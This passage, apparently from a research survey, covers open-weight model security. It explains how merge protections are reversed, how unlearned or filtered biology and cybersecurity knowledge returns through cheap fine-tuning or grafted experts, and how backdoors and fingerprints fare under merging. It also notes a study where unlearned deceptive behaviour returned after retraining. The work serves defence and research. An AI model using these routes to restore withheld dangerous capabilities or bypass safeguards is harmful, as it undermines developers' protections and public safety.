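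Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, showed in June 2026 that an attacker can largely undo all three of the first methods. They merged eight fine-tunes of ViT-B/32, a small image model, protecting one at a time, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. They did the same with fine-tunes of Qwen2-7B for following instructions, mathematics and programming. The table gives the average scores:

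| Protection | ViT-B/32: merged | ViT-B/32: merged after reversal | Qwen2-7B: merged | Qwen2-7B: merged after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | – | 49.1 | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5 | 66.4 | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| PaRaMS with some weights set to zero | 5.5 | 65.0 | 3.1 | 47.8 |
| MergeLock | 5.1 | 66.4 | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 47.1 |

The reversal works because anyone can download the base model. In the models Guo and colleagues examined, the fine-tuning update was typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the base weights. A protected model is therefore almost the same as the base model with the same disguise applied, and comparing it with the original base model reveals the disguise.

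The attacker doesn't need to know which protection the developer used, or whether there is one. Guo and colleagues applied the reversal to every model in the merge, and it did almost no harm to the unprotected ones. The merged ViT-B/32 score still recovered to 60.7 when all three protections were used together.

MergeBarrier held up slightly better because the fine-tuned changes in its feed-forward layers stayed hidden. Li and colleagues had argued that recovering those weights is computationally infeasible. That may be true, but the attack gets most of the skill back without them. Li and colleagues' own tests had already shown that merged models kept about 87 percent of their unprotected accuracy when only the feed-forward layers were protected. Most of MergeBarrier's effect therefore came from the attention layers, where the disguise is reversible.

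The same attack raised the merged score under MergeGuard from 34.0 to 50.6. Guo and colleagues did not test it on TRAP². It may not work there, because TRAP² uses training to make the update itself fragile and so has no disguise for the attack to remove.

### A proposed repair

Guo and colleagues proved that the error left in the attention weights after their reversal is never larger than the fine-tuning update. A small update therefore guarantees an accurate recovery, while a large one at least allows a big error. Their repair, anchor-repulsive fine-tuning, makes the update larger on purpose. It adds a penalty for each attention matrix that stays too close to its base version:

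loss = task loss + λ × Σ max(0, 0.05 × ‖θ₀‖ − ‖θ − θ₀‖)

(The paper prints "min" for "max", but its description of the penalty requires "max".) If the base matrix has size 100 and fine-tuning has moved it by 1, the penalty is 4λ, and it shrinks to zero once the matrix has moved by 5. The developer then disguises the attention matrices as before.

With this repair, the merged ViT-B/32 model scored 4.6, and the attack raised its score only to 27.4. The protected models averaged 88.1 percent on their own tasks, compared with 88.8 for ordinary fine-tunes. A larger image model gave similar results. For GPT-2, an unprotected merge scored 68.8 on language tasks, while a protected one scored 52.3 before the attack and 54.9 after it.

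These tests used only the attack that the repair was designed to stop, and free-riders can adapt too. It's also unclear how much extra distance large assistants need. Ordinary post-training changed one model's weights by more than 15 percent in Wang's comparison, and the reversal may be less accurate for such a model even without a repair.

### Ways around an unmergeable model

Even if this kind of protection works perfectly, the free-rider still has a working copy of the model, including any dangerous abilities. They can also combine its skills with another model's in one product without merging the two, by running both and sending each question to the more suitable one.

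Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a broken merge on a limited number of examples hardly repaired it, but a free-rider can instead fine-tune the protected model itself on the second skill. Fine-tunes made from the same disguised weights share the disguise, so they should usually merge with one another. The first three methods therefore hinder merging a protected model with other models descended from the public base, but not with its own descendants.

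Wei and colleagues used distillation to get around merge protection. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on a protected model's answers and then merged the copy. The merged model scored 82.3 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for a merge without protection. The researchers expect distillation to work against any protection that keeps the released model useful.

They consider distilling the protected model impractical because it takes too much computing time. For ViT-B/32, merging took 1.59 seconds and distillation 3.82 hours, while fine-tuning a new model from the base took only 2.57 hours. But distillation, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't require labelled examples, because the protected model supplies the labels. The free-rider needs only suitable inputs, and a few hours of computing won't deter a company that wants a valuable skill.

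Unmergeable weights also hinder harmless work. An adapter trained on the public base model won't work with a model whose attention weights the developer has disguised, and a research group can't combine that model with its own fine-tunes unless the developer shares the key.

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. The largest language model in these studies was the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, but developers now release models with hundreds of billions of weights.

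For now, these methods can stop casual merging. Someone who merges a protected model with standard software gets a useless result, and has to find a way to reverse the protection or pay for more training. This might keep hobbyists from accidentally weakening a model's refusals through a merge, but it doesn't stop people from removing refusals by fine-tuning.

The disguise should last longer if the base model is secret, because the attack by Guo and colleagues needs the original weights for comparison. The developer would also have to disguise any other closely related model it released. But outsiders would then have few compatible models to merge with the release, even without the disguise.

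## Removing or separating a capability before weights are released

Weights that are hard to merge still contain every ability the model has, so a developer worried about one ability may try to remove it before release. Researchers mostly test this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that include biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent. Lowering the score is fairly easy, but keeping it low is much harder once other people have the weights, because they can train the model further or add parts from a related model.

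### Subtracting a task vector

An early approach uses the same arithmetic as merging. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted subject and then subtracts the resulting task vector, τ, from the original weights:

θ = θ₀ − λτ

Here λ sets the strength of the subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, along with task-vector addition. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), subtraction should work when the unwanted task is unrelated or opposed to the abilities the developer wants to keep.

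That condition rarely holds exactly. If the original weights are (1.0, 0.0, −0.5) and τ is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.8), subtracting τ at full strength gives (1.2, −0.1, −1.3). If the model also uses the first weight for grammar, its grammar changes too. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls this problem weight entanglement and notes that ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent it.

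*SAGE* (2026) notes that the result also depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings and on λ. One remedy, NegMerge, fine-tunes several copies with different settings and keeps only the task-vector entries that have the same sign in every copy. From the task vectors (0.4, 0.1, −0.2), (0.5, −0.1, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, −0.1), it would keep the first and third entries and set the second to zero. *Unmerge* (2026) reverses a merging method that looks for a combined update in which two tasks interfere as little as possible. The reversed method separates the unwanted task from the others as far as possible.

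Even a successful subtraction is easy to reverse. Adding λτ to the new weights restores θ₀ exactly, and someone without τ can approximate it by fine-tuning on similar text.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods train the finished model to do worse on a chosen subject. The bluntest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes text on that subject less likely. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The biology score fell from 83.2 to 25.0 percent, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 82.4 to 28.1 percent, and the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems.

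A more selective method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal activations. It trains the model to reduce

‖h(target text) − cu‖² + α‖h(general text) − h₀(general text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ for the same activations before unlearning, and u for a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the activations for any text on the unwanted subject towards the same meaningless vector, cu. The second keeps the activations for all other text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

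RMU brought the biology score of the Qwen model down to 44.1 percent without lowering its MMLU score. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. They did the same for two other models and for eight other unlearning methods, including gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with normal training on general text. The table gives biology scores before and after this fine-tuning:

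| Method | Qwen3.5: before | Qwen3.5: after | Intern-S2: before | Intern-S2: after | Gemma 4: before | Gemma 4: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 82.2 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 77.4 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

The models can hardly have learned so much biology from the fine-tuning data, so most of the knowledge must still have been in their weights. Cybersecurity scores recovered less. Fine-tuning raised the score of the Qwen model treated with RMU from 27.5 to 40.6 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for the original model.

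Someone who wants the knowledge back can train on the subject itself, which is faster. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a small model that had unlearned biology with RMU caught up with an ordinary model after 50 steps of fine-tuning. Unlearned behaviour can return after even less training. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a model still gave deceptive answers only about 3 percent of the time after retraining on ten examples, but 88 percent of the time after twenty-five.

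### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to slow relearning. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks make less progress. Another, circuit breaking, trains adapters that leave activations for harmless text unchanged but shift those for harmful text so that they are at right angles to their original direction.

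O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, have consistently undone such defences. They did not test TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and still failed to resist fine-tuning.

The dozens of proposed defences are hard to compare because their designers test them against different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A defence that passes these tests may still fail against an attack they don't include.

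### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also keep the subject out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The filter started with a list of suspicious terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 specialist documents. About 8 percent of the pretraining documents contained two or more of these terms. The strong version of the filter removed all of those documents. A weaker version, used for the last stage of training, passed them to a small classifier that let harmless biology through. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

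The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but poorly on the biology questions. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the post-training defences. But 300 million tokens is only 0.05 percent of the amount used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such a fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time for someone who already has suitable text and the skill to use it.

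Maiwald and colleagues measured this cost for models that read protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but hardly affected performance on other proteins. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data until they caught up with the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. It required at least three times as much computation as it did for a model with 650 million weights.

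The training needed to recover a capability may therefore become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the evidence is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover, relative to their pretraining. They say this contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford (2026), whose *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* studied language models of up to 1.8 billion weights. In both studies, filtering lowered performance on the missing subject more in larger models.

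Access to data may matter more than computing power for restoring a capability that was filtered out. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not make up the loss from data on other families. Filtering should last longer if the missing data is secret or hard to collect, but most protein data is public.

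In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the missing knowledge. They rescaled the models' attention weights, which changed how fast the models learned but not their answers. After rescaling, the filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one in the same short fine-tuning run. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

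Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their results don't fully support this, because the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points lower than the unfiltered one on questions it had not seen, though that difference is uncertain with only three training runs for each model. They also give a more general proof by constructing a model that contains no information about the answers to a task but still learns it in one step. Showing that knowledge is absent therefore doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow.

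### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that their models, trained on filtered data, could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a web search. Filtering doesn't prevent this because it leaves intact the general ability to understand a passage and answer questions about it, which developers want to keep. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences the researchers tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

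A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) gives this as a reason why separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence may be impossible. The company also doubts that the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge is always clear. It still considers separation worth pursuing for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and cites *Deep Ignorance* and similar work by Anthropic as early evidence.

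Thinking Machines has not reported a separation experiment of its own. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous they could become without their safeguards. It also ran safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This judgement is about the capabilities of these two models and would not carry over to a stronger one.

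### Training a capability into removable parts

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants one version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for everyone else has to pretrain two models. It would be much cheaper to train one model with virology in a separate part that the developer can leave out.

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, builds a model from experts that different data owners train separately on their own private data. The design is meant to respect data licences by letting a user include or leave out any expert without further training. The largest version has 37 billion weights, and adding the owners' experts to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41 percent over 31 tasks. Leaving out an expert removes what it learned from its owner's data, but the public expert may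 have learned about the same subject from public data.

Gradient routing aims to confine what a model learns about a target subject to chosen weights, so that the developer can remove it after training. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few attention heads and hidden units for the subject. Suppose a model has three weights and the third is reserved. If a text on the target subject calls for the update (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), the program applies only (0, 0, 0.3). For some of the general text, it temporarily sets the third weight to zero, so that the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

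They tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. They compared the result with RMU and with two filters, one that removed only articles labelled as biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model until it knew as much biology as an ordinary one:

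| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter, strict | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was as durable as strict filtering and kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It made training on general knowledge less efficient by about 6 percent.

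The main advantage of masking is that it tolerates labelling errors. The developer can't label every document correctly, and with filtering, the whole model learns from every document that is missed. With masking, the model soon comes to rely on the reserved weights for the subject, so unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates those weights too. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but the rest of its weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens.

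*Memorization Sinks* (2025) had worse results when it used a similar method to confine memorised passages to particular units. The model did worse than an ordinary one even with those units in place, and removing them damaged its general performance further. The two studies' results may differ because a broad subject such as biology is easier to separate than individual passages.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four specialized subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language). Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. Each module can be kept or deleted,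 so one training run yields 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 separate runs with filtering.

A company could switch these modules on for approved users of its online service, or delete them before an open release. Anthropic, which worked with AE Studio on GRAM, mentioned such methods in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. It has not used GRAM in its own products.

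GRAM worked better than filtering when some labels were missing. Roland and colleagues found that, with only half the data labeled, the GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. For filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Both methods left considerable ability in those subjects.

Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion weights. On a removed subject, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but they still did better than smaller models with the same subject removed. The fine-tuning test was mild, using only about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would recover some of the ability. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the post-training that turns a base model into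 an assistant.

### Separating knowledge in a finished model

GRAM and selective gradient masking require pretraining from scratch. Jin and colleagues propose REX, a method for models that are already trained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many experts. REX adds new experts and moves knowledge into them.

In each layer, the program picks the eight experts that the model uses much more often for the target subject than for general text. It would pick an expert that handles 9 percent of target tokens and 2 percent of general tokens over one that handles 12 percent and 11 percent. The program copies these eight experts and weakens the originals. During further training, text on the target subject changes only the copies, general text changes only the original experts, and the router learns to send each kind of text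 to the right group. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU to clean up what remains of the capability.

Much of the loss in capability comes from the clean-up. In Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. The copies did hold relevant knowledge, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score. But RMU, used in the clean-up, caused most of the further fall to 29.6 percent.

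After the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology scores with REX were 42.8 percent for Qwen3.5, 55.0 for Intern-S2 and 41.3 for Gemma 4, much lower than with any usable unlearning method. However, Jin and colleagues put the copies back before this fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the copies could absorb much of what would otherwise have revived the knowledge in the rest of the model. This procedure is useful to a developer who still has to post-train the model. The public version doesn't include the copies, and this comparison doesn't show how quickly an outsider who downloads it could bring the knowledge back.

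### Grafting a missing capability back

The experiments with REX include a direct test of grafting. After cleaning the rest of the model with RMU, Jin and colleagues returned the deleted experts without any further training:

| Model and test | Original | Experts removed and rest cleaned | Experts returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 32.4 | 80.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 29.6 | 61.9 |
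| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 33.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.2 | 46.5 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 26.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 29.4 | 38.9 |

The experts restored between 44 and 95 percent of the lost score, even though the clean-up had changed the weights around them. Similarly, Roland and colleagues could raise an ability smoothly back to the level of an ordinary model by turning its GRAM module up from zero to full strength. Anyone who obtains the withheld part can therefore upgrade the public model, and an approved user who receives the full model could leak just that part. In the 800-million-weight model, each GRAM module has 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes.

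A person may not need the developer's own module to add a missing capability. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data, and trained a separate adapter for each missing field. With the adapter for a field, the model did at least as well in that field as a model pretrained on it. Each adapter was trained on the same model it was used with, so the two matched exactly.

No one seems to have published a test of the remaining case, in which someone takes the capability from an independent relative of the restricted model. The likely result depends on when the developer removed the capability.

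If the developer used unlearning, relatives from before that step share the pretrained weights, so the usual conditions for transfer hold. Let u be the change from unlearning and p the change from later post-training. The released model is then θ₀ + u + p. If the developer has also published the base model both before and after unlearning, anyone can calculate u and subtract it:

(θ₀ + u + p) − u = θ₀ + p

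This leaves the original base model with the new post-training, and it should work about as well as other grafts between closely related models. If u is unknown, averaging the released weights with those of a fine-tune of the original base model halves the weight change made by unlearning.

Merging has restored some abilities that models lost by accident, which suggests that this kind of merge can work. *Command A* (2025) reports that merging a specialist model with its original base model recovers much of what the specialist had lost while keeping its new skill. The trade-off was worse in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), where merging restored a mathematical prover's ability to use software tools but substantially lowered its success at proving theorems.

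Filtering the data before pretraining is a stronger barrier, because an unfiltered model from a separate pretraining run does not have compatible weights. Updates from models fine-tuned from the filtered model may also merge into it poorly. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that what an adapter has learned better survives a merge with other adapters if the base model already knew something about it. Averaging causes further loss. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that knowledge held by only one of the models fades quickly. Similarly, *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found that a merge preserves an emergent ability, one that training produced without aiming for it, only to the extent that the other models also have it. Someone who wants to restore a capability can avoid the loss from averaging by adding a single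 adapter at full strength.

Only one person has to pay the estimated $50 to $80 to retrain a model and restore the capability. That person can publish the weight change as an adapter, which anyone else with the same release can add in minutes without the training data.

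## Tracing which models a set of weights came from

A developer that discovers a backdoor in a model needs to warn everyone who uses models made from it. A licence that forbids certain uses of a model and its descendants is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which models are descendants, and so are the legal duties of people who modify models. But a weight file consists mostly of numbers, and nothing in it has to show where they came from.

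Merging makes ancestry harder to record. A fine-tune has one parent, so a base model and its fine-tunes form a family tree, but a merge has at least two, which turns the tree into a more general graph. Suppose A, B and E are fine-tunes of the same base model, C is a merge of A and B, and D is a merge of C and E. D then has five ancestors and three routes back to the base. A backdoor in A could have reached D through C, and five sets of licence terms may apply to D.

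It is hard to judge a merged model's risks from only one of its parents. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight public merges and their parents made false statements, answered harmful requests or obeyed instructions hidden in a text. The merged models usually scored close to their best or worst parent, and rarely close to the parents' average.

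### What Hugging Face records about parents

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parents and label it as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these labels to draw the family graphs of 1.86 million models, some of which go back nearly 40 generations. They describe merges as considerably rarer than other derivatives but give no total. They left merges out of their main analysis so that each model had at most one parent, and when they measured the shape of whole families, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge.

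Chen and colleagues did count merges. Of the 1.82 million models on the site in June 2025, 540,838 named a parent:

| Kind of derivative | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes, including adapters | 427,475 | 79.0% |
| Quantised copies | 100,564 | 18.6% |
| Merges | 12,799 | 2.4% |

One merge of small Llama 3.2 models lists 65 parents. The total is much lower than the nearly 30,000 merged models that Wei and colleagues counted on the site, perhaps because many people label a model as a merge without naming its parents.

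Merges complicate the graph out of proportion to their number, because routes multiply at every merge. If each generation merges two models from the generation before, ten generations produce up to 1,024 routes to a single model. Chen and colleagues traced every route from a base model to a model without descendants and found about a million. Merging was the most common step in 48.5 percent of them.

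To check the labels, the researchers examined 378 text models from the most downloaded tenth. Of the 177 labeled with a parent, 172 had the correct one, but 79 of the 201 with no parent listed did have one. The labels therefore captured only 172 of 251 derived models, or 68.5 percent. Some developers forget to add the label. Google, for example, didn't link the assistant version of Gemma 2B to its base model. Others can't add one because the site has no label for distillation or for converting a file to another format.

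Labels are probably even less complete for obscure models, and deletions create further gaps. In an average week, people removed 127 models that had descendants, which left 528 other models untraceable. The site's records often lack ancestry and other details, so Longpre, Akiki and colleagues paid trained annotators to record them for 2,875 popular models (*Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). These models accounted for about half of all downloads, but annotating all two million models this way would be impractical.

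Counts from 2026 depend on the same labels. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen models and 11 percent from Meta's Llama. It counted only derivatives that had more than five downloads and descended from one of about 1,500 well-known language models. The figures combine different kinds of derivative, so they don't show how many were merges.

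### How licences change between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In 15 percent of the pairs, or about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. They then ranked the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of these changes. This order runs broadly from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones, and 84 percent of the changes follow it. If the changes were random, any ranking would fit about half of them.

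Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the licence on. When a derivative is listed under a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. A person who downloads the derivative sees only the permissive licence and may never learn of Google's terms. Anyone who merges the derivative with other models can then pass the mistake on to many more descendants.

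The conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* says these licence changes often violate the parent model's terms, but the longer version of the paper says only that they might. A new licence isn't always a breach, because some licences allow different terms for modified versions. The study shows how often the licence labels change, but counting violations would require checking the conditions in each case.

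### Testing weights for a common ancestor

If the labels are missing or false, the weights can provide evidence of where they came from. The simplest test is to measure how similar two models' weights are, as Wang did for base models and their assistants, but anyone can defeat it by reordering the units.

Comparing outputs is even less reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that the next-token predictions of two separately trained models were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2.

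Zhu and colleagues instead use the order of the hidden units as evidence. Their program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, units in the same position usually pair up, such as the seventh with the seventh. If the two started from different random weights, the pairs are in random order. A layer with only four units has 24 possible orders, so unrelated models would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. A chance match is much less likely in real models, because their layers have thousands of units and the program combines the results from all layers.

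The result is a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance. An investigator who treats values below 0.01 as proof of a link will wrongly link 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs of models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

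The p-value is exact as long as at least one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way. A developer who trained its own model normally can therefore trust the false-alarm rate, whatever the other party has done. But the other party can still escape detection by reordering the units after fine-tuning.

A second version of the test closes this gap. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies their results, so anyone who reorders the units has to move both sets together. The test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the matchings agree. They should agree only if the models are related. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its values for 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost exactly as true p-values would be, and it again found every related pair. It also worked after the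 researchers replaced a feed-forward layer with one twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to imitate the original. They tried this separately for each of a model's 32 layers.

The second test works on models of different sizes and can locate copied layers. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had kept. The researchers also used the first test on individual matrices and found parts of Mistral 7B in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a partly different architecture.

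Neither test distinguishes a parent from a sibling, which is a serious limitation for merges. Every fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B shares an ancestor with every merge of such fine-tunes, whether or not it went into the merge. An investigator who has the base model and the right candidate fine-tunes could try comparing their task vectors with the merge's. If two task vectors are equally long and at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each of them and 0 to a third vector at right angles to both. For an average of twelve such vectors, the similarity to each falls to 0.29. This won't work if the merge includes an unpublished fine-tune or if someone has disguised the weights.

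These tests don't detect distillation, because the student has its own weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents another fingerprinting method, lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Comparing weights can reveal that this model descends from Qwen, but not what it learned from DeepSeek-R1.

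### Fingerprints that the owner plants

A company that suspects a rival of using its model often can't get the rival's weights and can only ask the rival's chatbot questions. To prepare for this, the company can train its model before release to give a secret answer to a secret input. This fingerprint is in effect a harmless backdoor, and merging can weaken it as it can any other backdoor.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, designed a fingerprint to survive this dilution. The owner doesn't know which models someone will merge with its own, so the method uses the base model as a stand-in for them:

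θ_diluted = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

First, a program dilutes the owner's model by keeping only a tenth of its task vector (α = 0.1). It then searches for a string of near-gibberish that almost makes the diluted model answer with a chosen word, such as "transformer", but doesn't have this effect on the base model. Finally, it trains the owner's model until the diluted version answers the string with that word. The whole process takes less than ten minutes. It lowered WizardMath's score on school mathematics only from 41.3 to 41.2 percent.

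Yamabe and colleagues merged the fingerprinted WizardMath with other descendants of Llama 2 7B. The fingerprint still worked when WizardMath's share was only 10 percent, whereas two earlier kinds of fingerprint had nearly disappeared at 50 percent. They also added six other models one at a time. The fingerprint survived every addition with most merging methods, but with TIES it vanished once they included Swallow, a Japanese model. It also worked every time after ordinary fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation and removing half the weights, but not after removing 60 percent.

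None of seven other models gave the secret word, which is encouraging, but seven is too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low. A dishonest company could also make a deliberate false claim by searching for an input that makes a rival's open-weight model produce a certain word, then presenting the pair as its own fingerprint. Owners could guard against suspicion of doing this by lodging the pair with a third party before releasing the model.

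Unlike the tests for a common ancestor, a fingerprint can show which particular fine-tune went into a merge. But it can't help with models that were already public before their owner thought of planting one. Yamabe and colleagues don't expect it to survive distillation either, since a student is unlikely to see the secret input. The table compares the three tests:

| | First independence test | Second independence test | MergePrint |
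|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Both models' weights, same architecture | Both models' weights | Questions and answers |
| False alarms | Set by the investigator | About as expected in 141 pairs | None in 7 models |
| After fine-tuning | Works | Works | Works |
| After merging | Should show a common ancestor only | Should show a common ancestor only | Usually identifies the fine-tune |
| After layer copying | Works on matching parts | Works and locates the layers | Uncertain |
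| After distillation | Fails | Fails | Unlikely to work |

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. A few days later, in a paper on GitHub, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer reuses an ordinary model's weights to make a mixture of experts and then trains it further.

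*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by how widely the weights vary in the four attention matrices of each layer. For each kind of matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation in every layer, which gives one list of numbers per model. They then calculated the correlation between two models' lists, where 1 means that the numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion. Reordering the units doesn't affect this measure.

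The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most correlations among twelve models from various developers were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents and found that a mixture of experts that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model still had a pattern similar to its parent's. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were also very similar. The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025).

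Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", had important innovations in its architecture, and was trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. This could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse another company's code without using its weights. The Decoder reported that someone later deleted the accusers' analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

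The correlations justify suspicion but fall well short of proof. The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number. Two lists that both rise steadily can correlate strongly without a common origin; the correlation between (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 6) is 0.99. Similar training methods might produce similar trends across layers, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9 even though the researchers treated them as separate models. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated ones would score above 0.9.

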